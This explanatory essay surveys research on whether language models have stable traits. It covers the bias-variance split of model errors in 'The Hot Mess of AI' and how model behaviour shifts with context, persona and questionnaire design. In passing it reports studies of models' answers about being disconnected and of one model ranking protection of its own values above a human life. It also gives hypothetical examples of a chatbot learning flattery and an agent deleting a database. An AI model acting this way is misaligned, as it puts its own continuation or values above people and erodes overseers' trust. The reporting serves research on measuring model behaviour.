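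A disposition that depends on something outside its bearer is easy to mistake for an intrinsic one. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker observed that his front-door key would lose its disposition to open his door if somebody changed the lock. One reply is that the key's real disposition is to open locks of a certain type, which it would keep. Suppose that a model regularly agrees with a user, Anna, who favours lower taxes, and that Anna then changes her mind. If the model still defends lower taxes, it was disposed to favour that policy, and its agreement with her depended on her opinions. If it switches sides when she does, it is disposed to agree with whatever the user says. Its agreement with Anna before she changed her mind is consistent with either disposition.

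### Belief as a set of dispositions

Some philosophers think that beliefs are made up of dispositions. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, treats believing something as no more than being disposed to do and experience certain things. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to go to the fridge when they want a beer, say there is beer in it if asked, and feel surprised if there is none. Schwitzgebel calls the cluster of dispositions that people associate with a belief its dispositional stereotype.

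Nobody has to match the stereotype completely, so there are in-between cases. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel describes people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but are disposed to act as if their own were superior. He thinks it is not quite right to say either that they have the belief or that they lack it. The CV system could show a similar pattern if it answered, when asked, that a candidate's place in the list is irrelevant but still favoured whoever came first. A dispositionalist can describe that system completely by giving its answers and choices, without deciding which reveals what it "really" believes. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reject the dispositional account. Its supposed advantage is that it can handle in-between cases while representationalism, which explains belief by what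 is stored in the head, cannot.

Schwitzgebel's view is difficult to apply to machines because it refers to experience. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, call a theory wide dispositionalism if the dispositions that make up a belief include dispositions to have conscious experiences, and narrow dispositionalism if they do not. On Robert Stalnaker's narrow version, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. Stalnaker defines each in terms of the other, so an observer has to attribute beliefs and desires together, from a whole pattern of action.

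Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply these theories to language agents, which combine a language model with stored records of observations, goals and plans. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville, where one agent's starting description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited the residents, asked what activities they would like and added their suggestions to its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents have beliefs and desires under narrow dispositionalism. On Schwitzgebel's theory, an agent without consciousness could be at most a borderline believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini prefer the narrow view, partly because people could plausibly know that visiting aliens had beliefs while still unsure whether the aliens were conscious. They accept that on some versions of the narrow view even a simple program trained by reward and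 penalty would have beliefs, provided that it responded to changes around it in ways that served its goals.

### A formal definition of a model's traits

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to state such claims mathematically. It starts with a probability distribution over input contexts, and the model responds to each context drawn from it. A trait measure *m* is a function that takes a set of these context-response pairs and returns a score, such as the percentage of truthful answers. A trait is a particular score, *s*. The smaller the mean squared deviation of the model's scores from *s*, the more consistently it exhibits the trait. A character is a list of traits, and a model acts as a consistent character on those inputs if it exhibits all of them consistently.

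The flattery example doesn't specify a distribution of inputs. If every trait is tied to one, flattering 72.5 per cent of the time and flattering 12.5 per cent of the time are different traits on different distributions, and one model can have both.

In one experiment, Ward and colleagues drew 100 yes-or-no questions from a set about attitudes to LGBTQ people, calculated the percentage of hostile answers, and repeated this 100 times. GPT-4 had the lowest percentages, and they varied the least, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-3 were more hostile and less consistent. Another experiment tested logical coherence. For example, a model that agreed that birds have wings and that a blackbird is a bird should also agree that blackbirds have wings. Claude-instant-1.2 was the most accurate and coherent model. Larger models did only somewhat better than smaller ones.

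"Consistent" here means that a model's scores have a small mean squared deviation from *s*. This deviation equals the variance of the score plus the squared distance between its average and *s*, and the variance shrinks as each score draws on more answers. Suppose the flattering model receives equal numbers of casual chats and code reviews, chosen at random, and its average score is 42.5 per cent. Scores based on 100 conversations typically differ from that average by about 5 points, and scores based on 10,000 by about half a point. With 10,000, the model would exhibit a 42.5 per cent trait very consistently, even though its rate of flattery is far from 42.5 per cent in both kinds of conversation. A coin would exhibit a 50 per cent trait in the same way. In the coherence experiment, Ward and colleagues also set the temperature to 0 and kept one fixed response per question, so the spread reflects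 which questions they drew and doesn't show whether the model would repeat its answers.

Ward and colleagues also define intention by a conditional. Suppose a user reports a heart attack and the model tells them to call an ambulance. If the model would recommend aspirin instead when told that an ambulance is already on its way, then it intended the user to call one. This is a claim about what the model would do under different conditions, so it needs the same care as the simple analysis. A model that answers at random may change its advice by chance, so they look for consistent adaptation over many examples.

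Later work has not agreed that language models meet the conditions for having beliefs and desires. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that these models have robust internal representations of the world, but leave open whether they have robust dispositions to act. They think this depends mainly on whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as the pursuit of a goal. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. Ward and colleagues' own results give some reason for caution. Truthfulness and harmfulness held steady over an interaction in some contexts, but in others they mirrored the model's earlier behaviour in the same conversation.

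## How much of a model's error is systematic?

A chatbot that gives a nurse the wrong dose of a drug may give the same wrong dose to everyone who asks, or it may give a different dose each time and occasionally the right one. Statisticians describe this difference using statistical bias, which is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one, and variance, which is how widely its answers spread around their own average. Statistical bias is narrower than bias in the sense of a departure from a norm, because it exists only where there is a correct answer.

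### Splitting the error in two

Suppose a multiple-choice question has three options, A, B and C, and A is correct. We can write each answer in one-hot format, as three numbers with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others, so A is (1, 0, 0) and B is (0, 1, 0). An answer's score is the sum of the squared differences between its numbers and those of the correct answer, so a right answer scores 0 and a wrong one scores 1 + 1 = 2.

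Now suppose a model answers A 10 per cent of the time and B 90 per cent. Its expected error is 0.9 × 2 = 1.80. Its average answer is (0.1, 0.9, 0), and the squared distance from there to the correct answer is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62. This is the squared bias. The individual answers lie at an average squared distance of 0.18 from (0.1, 0.9, 0), and this is the variance. The two parts always add up to the whole:

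error = bias² + variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use the name "error-incoherence" for the share of the error that comes from variance. For this model it is 0.18 ÷ 1.80 = 0.10. Other patterns of answers give other shares:

| Answers (A is correct) | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 10%, B 90% | 1.80 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
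| A 10%, B 45%, C 45% | 1.80 | 1.215 | 0.585 | 0.325 |
| A, B and C a third each | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

The first two models are wrong equally often, but more of the second model's error is variance because it spreads its wrong answers over both wrong options. The third model guesses at random, yet half its error is bias because its average answer is far from A. A model can therefore have statistical bias without favouring a wrong option.

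The fourth model's mistakes are all the same, yet nine tenths of its error counts as variance. Whenever all of a model's wrong answers to a question fall on one option, its error-incoherence equals its share of correct answers. A high figure may therefore mean only that mistakes are infrequent, even if the model makes the same one each time.

For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues add up the variances and divide by the sum of the errors. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time can get very different scores. One might answer nine questions in ten correctly every time and always choose the same wrong option on the tenth, which gives 0. The other might behave like the fourth model on every question, which gives 0.90. Users could learn to avoid the questions the first model gets wrong, but the second could get any question wrong.

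The split also depends on what the experimenter varies between repetitions. Suppose a CV system always picks the first-listed CV. If each pair keeps its order, the system gives the same answer every time and its error-incoherence is 0. If the experimenter shuffles the order between repetitions, the system picks the better candidate half the time and its error-incoherence is 0.5, the same as if it chose at random, so its consistent response to order counts as variance.

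### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues asked whether advanced AI would fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose failures serve no goal. In the summer of 2025 they tested the reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tests included difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

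They collected at least 30 answers to each question. On GPQA and MMLU, they put ten different sets of worked sample questions before the real one and drew three answers with each set, so some of the variance may come from the model responding to the samples in a regular way. On SWE-bench, the target was a program that passed every automatic test. Their main multiple-choice results use an error measure based on the logarithms of probabilities, but squared error, as used in the worked example, produced similar patterns.

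Hägele and colleagues then sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. On one safety question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options in almost every sample, but they picked this example because its variance was among the highest. Some safety questions offered no options and so had no target answer. For those, they converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured only how much the answers varied, which also mostly increased with reasoning length.

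Model size had a less uniform effect. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on MMLU questions of every difficulty. On easy questions their error-incoherence fell, so the remaining errors were more often the same mistake repeated. On the hardest questions it tended to rise, though this trend was noisy. Bias shrank at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, but variance shrank much more slowly on the hard ones. Gemma 3 models also became more incoherent on the hardest MMLU questions as size increased, but Llama 3 models did not.

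Hägele and colleagues also ran an experiment that replaced language with a problem that has an exact solution. They trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a function, in this case one shaped like a bowl in four dimensions. Each network produced a step from its current position, then continued from wherever that step led, for 2,048 steps. They ran each network from 4,096 starting points and measured how far from the bottom it finished. Larger networks finished closer, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error. They conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. The networks always produced their most probable token, so the variance came from the different starting points and not from random sampling.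 The largest network had only about five million weights, far fewer than a chatbot has.

*The Hot Mess of AI* also includes an earlier survey, in which five people ranked 60 organisms, humans, institutions and AI models by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. The second group tended to rank entities as less coherent if the first group had ranked them as more intelligent. The survey measured people's opinions, so it is only indirect evidence of how the entities behave.

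### Length or difficulty?

Models usually reason for longer about harder questions, and accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer. Sorting questions by length therefore cannot separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, so Hägele and colleagues compared answers to the same question. They split each question's samples at the median length and found much higher error-incoherence in the longer half, both on GPQA and on SWE-bench, where they measured length in actions instead of reasoning. Accuracy was nearly the same in both halves.

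This comparison controls well for differences in difficulty between questions. The similar accuracy also rules out the explanation that the long attempts were just the failed ones. But the comparison does not establish that longer reasoning makes answers scatter. A question may have one wrong option that looks right at a glance and two more that only a long argument could make plausible. Long attempts would then produce a wider range of answers, whichever model made them. The sample questions placed before the real one might also have influenced both the length of an attempt and its answer.

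Another experiment by Hägele and colleagues gives better evidence about cause. When they raised the models' reasoning budgets, the developers' setting for how much a model may reason, performance improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning itself caused incoherence, incoherence should have risen. Unusually long reasoning therefore looks more like a symptom of an unsettled attempt than its cause, but it can still help someone decide which answers to check.

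The causes may also differ from case to case. The LessWrong post *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes a model that loses track of information from early in a long context from one that never looked for the information it needed. Restating the information just before the decision should help the first model, while a prompt to investigate should help the second. The post proposes these tests but reports no results.

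### Combining several answers

Ensembling combines several attempts into one answer. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, each giving a probability for every option, and averaged the probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. In the worked example, averaging nine answers from the model that picks B 90 per cent of the time would cut its variance from 0.18 to 0.02, but its error only from 1.80 to 1.64.

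With a majority vote instead of an average, the same model would choose B almost every time and its error would rise toward 2, while a model that was right 60 per cent of the time would become right almost always. Neither averaging nor voting suits an agent whose actions are irreversible because, as Hägele and colleagues point out, such an agent usually can't return to the starting point and try again.

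Voting can also expose the systematic errors in a model that is nearly always right. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) took school arithmetic problems and generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. They counted a failure only when the majority of a model's attempts missed the right answer. In one problem about coloured balls, 82 per cent of the failures by gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort, involved the fraction 2/7. In one attempt, it calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Failures became more concentrated as the number of votes increased, because voting removed more random slips. Since this method selects for systematic errors, the 82 per cent is not their share of all the model's mistakes. But it shows that a model with an error rate well below one per cent can still have a specific weakness that would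 not be visible in a score averaged over all the versions.

### What the share of variance leaves out

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined target, which open-ended tasks and hidden goals do not provide, and that they did not investigate why error-incoherence rises. They also divide bias into two parts. One is the average gap between what a model does and the objective its developers trained it on. The other is the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. Suppose developers want a chatbot to give honest advice but train it to earn high ratings from users, and users rate flattery highly. A chatbot that flatters everyone then has almost no bias of the first kind but a lot of the second.

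They believe their own tasks involved no meaningful gap of the second kind. They worry, though, that such gaps could come to dominate, because greater capability reduces variance and the first part of bias but does nothing to correct a badly chosen objective. This limits their broader conclusion, that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably be inconsistent and resemble industrial accidents. An experiment with well-chosen objectives could hardly have revealed the consistent pursuit of a bad one. (Whether a consistent error would point to a goal at all is a further question.)

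The sharpest criticism came in another LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. One of its objections is that a ratio doesn't measure how large the errors are, let alone how harmful. The post questions why high incoherence should be reassuring in a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. The arithmetic of the worked example supports this objection. Suppose a coding agent deletes a customer's database once in every thousand runs. It is right 99.9 per cent of the time and always fails in the same way, so its error-incoherence on that task is 0.999, but the customer would still want to know about the risk of deletion.

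The post also objects that a broken model that always gives the same answer, or even a rock, would count as highly coherent. This is true of the broken model, because its variance is zero. A rock has no score until someone specifies a task and decides what counts as the rock's answer. Neither case undermines the measurements, which concern capable models, but both show how far the technical term is from the everyday word. People normally call an agent coherent when its actions fit together, and an agent can repeat the same mistake every time without its actions fitting together. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* used "incoherence", but the later text uses "error-incoherence", which is less likely to mislead.

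The post argues that the results on model size are mixed and lean against the claim that larger models are more incoherent. For example, Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions. Hägele and colleagues' revised summary similarly describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. They call the dominance of variance on long tasks their most robust finding, and the criticisms of the claim about size mostly don't affect it.

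### Evidence from later models

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a replication, but it uses a different method and reaches a different conclusion. A model may give conflicting answers because a question is ambiguous or because the model is only breaking a tie, so the paper uses 175 new short questions for which neither explanation is plausible, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. It samples each model 20 times per question and uses a judge model to sort the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at the same time.

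In tests by Graham and colleagues, sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, where 1 would mean no contradictions. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned to write insecure code averaged about 2.4, so the method can detect contradictions. But a model that always gave the same bad advice would also get a perfect score. The questions were short, and Graham's team switched reasoning off or set it low in every model that had it, so the results don't show whether long reasoning is still associated with scattered errors in 2026 models.

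Graham and colleagues also re-examined the raw data from the Hot Mess experiments and report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend. Both results can be correct, because variance makes up a growing share of the error whenever bias falls faster than variance, even if the answers are becoming steadier. When a model names a single option each time, the logarithmic measure treats practically all the error as variance as soon as the model's most frequent answer is the right one. A model that was right 60 per cent of the time and chose the same wrong option in the other 40 would have a variance share close to 1 on this measure, compared with 0.6 on squared error. The main GPQA and MMLU results for Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini are less exposed to this problem, because those models gave a probability for each option.

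*MortarBench* (2026), a test of agents that process mortgage applications, examines whether errors recur by posing each question with two different sets of documents. Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to get the second version wrong after an error on the first as after a correct answer. The ratio was 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 3.0 for Mistral. *MortarBench* treats a ratio of 1 as pure chance, but guessing can also produce a ratio well above 1. A model that always answers 90 questions correctly, and has an even chance of being wrong each time it answers any of ten others, would have a 50 per cent chance of a second error after a first error and about a 2.6 per cent chance after a correct first answer. Its ratio would be 19, even though it holds no fixed wrong belief. High ratios show that errors cluster on particular questions, but finding out whether a model repeats the same wrong answers would require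 comparing the answers themselves.

Two further studies found clearer cases of repeated error. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), three models had to select genes that met a statistical threshold. They usually returned the same list from run to run, but some of those lists had little or nothing in common with the correct one. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared the sequences of actions four models took when repeating the same task. Consistent behaviour was associated with higher accuracy overall, but on hard tasks, 52 of the 61 cases of consistent behaviour ended in an answer scored as wrong. About 70 per cent of those 52 were genuine errors.

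## Do a model's traits survive a change of context?

A model can give the same answer every time it repeats a task and still answer differently when the context changes. Psychologists have argued for decades over how far this is true of people. In 1968 Walter Mischel argued that measured traits poorly predict what a person will do in a particular situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Psychology* lists him and the philosopher John Doris among the sceptics about character, whose position is called situationism. Upton defines it as the claim that a person's actual or perceived situation predicts and explains their behaviour better than their supposed traits do. In one of the experiments philosophers discuss most, students at Princeton Theological Seminary passed a man slumped in a doorway, and those in a hurry were much less likely to stop and help.

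Gilbert Harman and John Doris used such results to argue that most people lack virtues and vices that show in all kinds of situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* sets out their reasoning. If most people had such traits, well-designed experiments would find most people behaving accordingly, and the experiments do not find this. The article also distinguishes stability, or behaving the same way over time in the same situation, from consistency across situations. Someone who is always honest about money and always lies about their age is stable but not consistent. Sampling a model's answers to one prompt a hundred times tests its stability but not its consistency.

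Whole Trait Theory is a compromise between the two sides. It treats a trait as a distribution of momentary states, so an extravert is someone who is outgoing on average but may still be quiet at a funeral. Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, add that on this theory the variation has causes of its own, such as the person's goals, beliefs and emotions. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, express the general idea as a sum:

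behaviour = stable level + response to the situation + noise

In a study of Reddit posts, 72 to 74 per cent of the variation in trait-related behaviour was within individuals rather than between them, though that figure includes measurement noise.

### Two models in two contexts

If everyone responded to a situation in the same way, the sum would keep people in the same order wherever they were. A negotiation might make everybody less friendly, but the friendliest person at a party would still be the friendliest at the negotiating table. Harry and Feng therefore add a response that is specific to the person. An invented example shows why a model may need one too. Two models, M and N, each hold many conversations, and raters count the percentage of friendly replies:

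| | Small talk | Negotiation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 70 | 40 | 55 |
| N | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| Average | 60 | 50 | 55 |

The models have equal averages, so the difference between models explains none of the variation. Small talk is 5 points above the overall average and negotiation is 5 below. If context were the only influence, both models would score 60 in small talk and 50 in negotiation. M scores 10 points higher than this in small talk and 10 lower in negotiation, and the reverse is true of N. These differences are the interaction between model and context.

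To turn these numbers into shares, we square each score's distance from 55 and add the squares. The distances are 15, 15, 5 and 5 points, so the total is 500. Context contributes 4 × 5² = 100, or 20 per cent, and interaction contributes 4 × 10² = 400, or 80 per cent. M is friendlier in small talk and N is friendlier in negotiation, so neither is friendlier overall. Under Whole Trait Theory, we would also note that M's friendliness varies more, which the equal averages don't show.

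This assumes that the scores are accurate. If each score is based on only a hundred replies, some of the apparent interaction could be noise. Separating real interaction from noise requires repeated measurements in each context.

The shares of variation also depend on which contexts the experimenter picked. If a birthday message replaces the negotiation, and M scores 66 on it and N scores 46, M is 20 points ahead in both contexts, and the difference between the models accounts for 96 per cent of the variation. If a legal notice replaces the negotiation instead, and both models score 10 on it, context accounts for about 93 per cent. The models are the same in all three experiments. A statement like "context explains most of the behaviour" therefore needs a list of the contexts and a reason to think they resemble the ones that matter to whoever is asking.

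### Questionnaires

Much of the research on models' traits uses tests designed for people, such as personality inventories, political compass tests and surveys of moral opinion. Researchers have concluded from these tests, for example, that models lean liberal in politics and Western in their values. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) notes that the results shift with the language of the prompt, the required answer format and the order of the options.

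Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, found a more basic problem. They gave 56 models a 300-item personality inventory, with each item in a fresh conversation, and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. Agreeing with "I worry about things" counts toward neuroticism and agreeing with "I keep my cool" counts against it, so a neurotic respondent should agree with the first and disagree with the second. A respondent with a response bias, who leans toward one end of the scale whatever the item, will answer both the same way.

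Averaging the answers to each kind of item separates the two. If F is the average answer to items like the first and R the average answer to items like the second, on a scale from 1 to 5, then:

trait = 3 + (F − R) ÷ 2

response bias = (F + R) ÷ 2 − 3

A person who answers 5 to the items about worrying and 1 to the items about keeping cool has a trait score of 5 and no response bias. A model that answers 4 to everything has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a response bias of 1. An experimenter who used only the items about worrying would give this model a neuroticism score of 4, while one who used only the items about keeping cool would reverse its answers and give it a 2. Either score would look like a personality trait but would result from the choice of items.

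The models mostly resembled this example. People who agreed more with one kind of item tended to agree less with the other, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five traits. Models that agreed more with one kind tended to agree more with the other too, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.81. Meyer and colleagues calculate that response bias accounts for 81 to 90 per cent of the combined variation in traits and bias between models, compared with 9 to 16 per cent between people. Five models gave the same number in answer to every item. Proprietary models were less biased than open ones, and on two of the five traits they matched the median person. Even so, switching between the two kinds of item substantially changed the profiles of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus.

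The usual check on a questionnaire would not have revealed this, because it measures whether a respondent's answers to different items are consistent, and a response bias makes them consistent just as a trait does. Across 29 tests, models appeared more consistent than people when nearly all the items were scored in the same direction, but their consistency fell to about zero when the items were balanced between the two directions.

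In Meyer and colleagues' study, tasks did no better than questionnaires, even though tasks record choices instead of self-descriptions. Some of the 29 tests were tasks, such as choosing between two lotteries, and a model that favours option B will seem risk-seeking if the risky lottery is always B. This is the same kind of error as mistaking a preference for the label "A" for a judgement about a CV. These tasks required the model to choose a labelled option, so the result may not extend to tasks that involve writing a reply or using a tool.

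The figure of 81 to 90 per cent is a share of the differences between models, so a trait that all models had to the same degree would contribute nothing to it. In this case, the models' trait scores also clustered near the middle of the scale, so there was little sign of a strong shared personality. Meyer and colleagues nevertheless warn against concluding that models lack dispositions. An item such as "I like to go to parties" may be a poor measure of anything in a language model. The response bias was stable in size and direction within a given type of test, so it also looks like a disposition, though not the one the test was meant to measure. Some models leaned toward agreement and others toward disagreement, which makes sycophancy an unlikely explanation for the bias.

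In *PTCBench*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a shorter personality questionnaire to four models and two agent frameworks (software that lets a model work through a task in several steps). They varied the situation, using six places, such as a bar or a workplace, and six life events, such as a marriage or the loss of a job. They shuffled the answer options, which should cancel a bias toward options in a particular position, but not a bias toward agreeing. When no situation was given, repeated runs produced almost the same scores. After a "divorce", GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points on a scale that goes up to 60, and its neuroticism rose by 11.6.

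The instructions told the model to take the divorce into account, though, so it may only have been answering as a recently divorced person would. GPT-4o-mini can adopt a personality on request, scoring 52.5 for extraversion when Yu and colleagues told it to be highly extraverted and 20.9 when they told it to be the opposite. The sizes of the shifts are also uncertain. The paper reports that Claude Sonnet 4's conscientiousness and agreeableness each fell by more than 12 points after a divorce, but its table of average effects gives only 0.07 for the same model and event. Rises and falls may partly cancel in the average, but the two figures are still hard to reconcile.

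*PTCBench* includes a comparison that bears on whether to attribute traits to a model or to the system built on it. When the framework AutoGen ran on GPT-4o-mini, its conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points in several places, while GPT-4o-mini's own score typically fell by about 2. If those figures are right, a personality profile of the model would be a poor guide to the system built on it.

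### Changing the task around the question

Trhlik and colleagues varied what the model was writing, which changes all the time in ordinary use. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, had to choose between two options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. In a fifth, "neutral" context, they answered the question without a writing task. No context told the model to be somebody else, although the video script required the first person.

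In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six questions, such as which has the better "vibes" and which is more democratic. The models repeated each comparison 20 times, and Trhlik and colleagues swapped the order of the options and excluded choices that changed with it. They then tested whether a model's choices differed between two contexts by more than chance would explain. The difference was significant in 37 per cent of 300 tests, where chance alone would produce about 5 per cent. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context made a significant difference in 22 of 60 tests, compared with 3 of 30 for rewording the instructions and 8 of 150 for changing the temperature.

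The changes were also in the same direction for every model. Earlier research had found that ChatGPT favoured countries of the Global North. In the new experiment, every model leaned further toward the North than its average in the neutral context, and further toward the South in the video script. The neutral context, a bare question, is one of the more extreme in the set, so an audit that uses only bare questions would exaggerate the models' average lean toward the North.

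The second experiment tested values. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had argued in 2025 that large models have coherent preferences, which can be used to calculate exchange rates, such as how much money a model would trade for a life. Trhlik and colleagues repeated a smaller version of that research with 50 outcomes in the five contexts. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed. Rankings in different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, and saving lives generally ranked higher than receiving money, which ranked higher than debt. Yet 61 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

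Exchange rates were even less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. That figure overstates the typical change because it compares the extremes of five estimates. Between any two contexts, the rate typically changed by a factor of about 1.55, which is still a lot for a number that someone might quote as the value a model places on a life.

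Trhlik and colleagues also ran an exploratory test without forced choices. Nine models wrote 2,500 texts each on 100 topics, again in five contexts, and automatic classifiers scored the texts for six emotions and five personality traits. For every trait, the experimenters ranked the nine models in each context and measured how well the five rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement ranged from 0.36 for fear to 0.90 for surprise, and averaged 0.66. On average, the difference between models accounted for 40 per cent of the variation, context for 40 and interaction for 20. The averages conceal large differences:

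| Trait | Agreement between rankings | Model | Context | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 0.90 | 48% | 43% | 9% |
| Disgust | 0.71 | 69% | 15% | 16% |
| Anger | 0.69 | 46% | 14% | 41% |
| Joy | 0.50 | 9% | 71% | 21% |
| Fear | 0.36 | 9% | 72% | 20% |

Anyone claiming that one of these models writes more joyfully than another would need to specify the context, because the models mostly become more or less joyful together and their order is unstable. Context matters much less for claims about surprise. But all these differences were tiny. The experimenters compared each text with one by GPT-5.2 on the same topic, and the median difference was 0.3 percentage points. The same model ranked first for extraversion in all five contexts, yet average extraversion scores across all models and contexts spanned only 0.3 points, so even a stable ranking can reflect a difference too small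 for readers to notice.

### Assigned personas

Many operators begin their instructions by giving the model a persona, which is also part of the context. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the persona affects a model's kindness. Two models answer the same question, often taken from Reddit, without being told what the test is about. A third model judges which answer better fits a description of kindness. Each model both answers and judges, and the judgments of models that score well count for more. These judgments are combined into a "trust score" for each model.

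Chang and colleagues tested five models, each with five personas: neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate. They attribute 79 per cent of the variance in the 25 trust scores to the persona and 21 per cent to the model, and conclude that models have meaningful dispositions that persist across prompts.

The conclusion may be right, but the split is weaker evidence than it looks. The calculation averages each model's scores over its five personas, attributes the differences between those averages to the model (21 per cent of the variation), and attributes the rest to persona, including any interaction between model and persona. Applied to M and N, the same method would attribute 100 per cent of the variation to context, although context by itself accounts for only 20 per cent. Even if the 25 scores were assigned to the models at random, the method would attribute about 17 per cent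 of the variation to the models on average. The 21 per cent would be well above chance if the personas shifted all five models in much the same way, but it might not be if they affected each model differently, and the calculation does not separate these cases.

The choice of personas matters as well. Chang and colleagues wanted positive ones that people might really use, and a cruel persona would probably have increased the persona's share. In another test they gave five models no persona and varied the source of the questions instead:

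| Source of the questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet | Grok 4 | GPT 4.1 | DeepSeek v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 1567 | 1530 | 1468 | 1478 | 1419 |
| Dilemmas about AI risk | 1543 | 1538 | 1493 | 1433 | 1468 |
| Requests to an assistant | 1568 | 1460 | 1559 | 1403 | 1448 |

These ratings are relative, like those of chess players. When their variation is split in the same way as that of the scores of M and N, the model accounts for about 71 per cent and the interaction between model and context for 29 per cent. Context alone accounts for almost none, because a set of questions that made every model kinder would leave relative ratings unchanged. Gemini ranked first for kindness with all three sets of questions, but Grok ranked fourth with one set and a close second with another.

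*EigenBench* also allows a comparison between models' self-ratings and their answers to other people's questions. Eight models rated their own kindness from 1 to 7. Grok 4 gave itself a 7 but came sixth when the models' answers were judged, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest rating, 6.13, and came third. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3 also gave themselves 7 and came first and second, so the self-ratings had some value, but they were too close together to distinguish the models reliably. On conservatism, Claude again gave itself the lowest rating and came second. The judged answers are better evidence about behaviour because answering questions is something the models do for users, but both measures consist of text, and neither involves a choice that requires the model to give something up.

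### No traits, or conditional ones?

These experiments could mean that models have no traits and merely respond to whatever is in front of them. Meyer and colleagues take this possibility seriously, since developers build models to respond to context. The objection is that the same reasoning would apply to people. Harry and Feng found that models acting out a fixed written profile varied less from one situation to another than real people did, so if such variation were enough to rule out traits, people would have fewer traits than the models that imitate them.

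The other reading is that models have conditional traits, of the form "does M in contexts of kind C". Doris similarly rejects general courage in people but accepts "local" traits, such as courage when sailing in rough weather with friends. Han and colleagues favour a similar reading for models with an assigned personality. They gave the same personality instructions to agents in small talk, a dispute over a refund, a joint decision about which artworks to save from a fire, and a conversation with someone in distress. A judge model could tell agents with opposite personalities apart more easily in the small talk and the joint decision than in the other two settings. Han and colleagues compare this variation to human flexibility. However, part of it may come from how personality was measured, since the share of positive emotional words was about 10 per cent for agreeable agents and 5 per cent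 for disagreeable ones in all four settings.

The evidence from Trhlik and colleagues fits conditional traits better than no traits, because the changes they found were regular. A model that merely reacted to each prompt should also have reacted to new wording. When they reworded the instructions for Llama 3.3 70B but kept the contexts the same, a country moved by an average of 0.36 places out of 15, compared with 1.03 places between contexts on the subjective questions. A few traits can be attributed without naming a context, at least within the range of the tests. For example, all five models put saving lives above receiving money in most comparisons, whatever they were writing.

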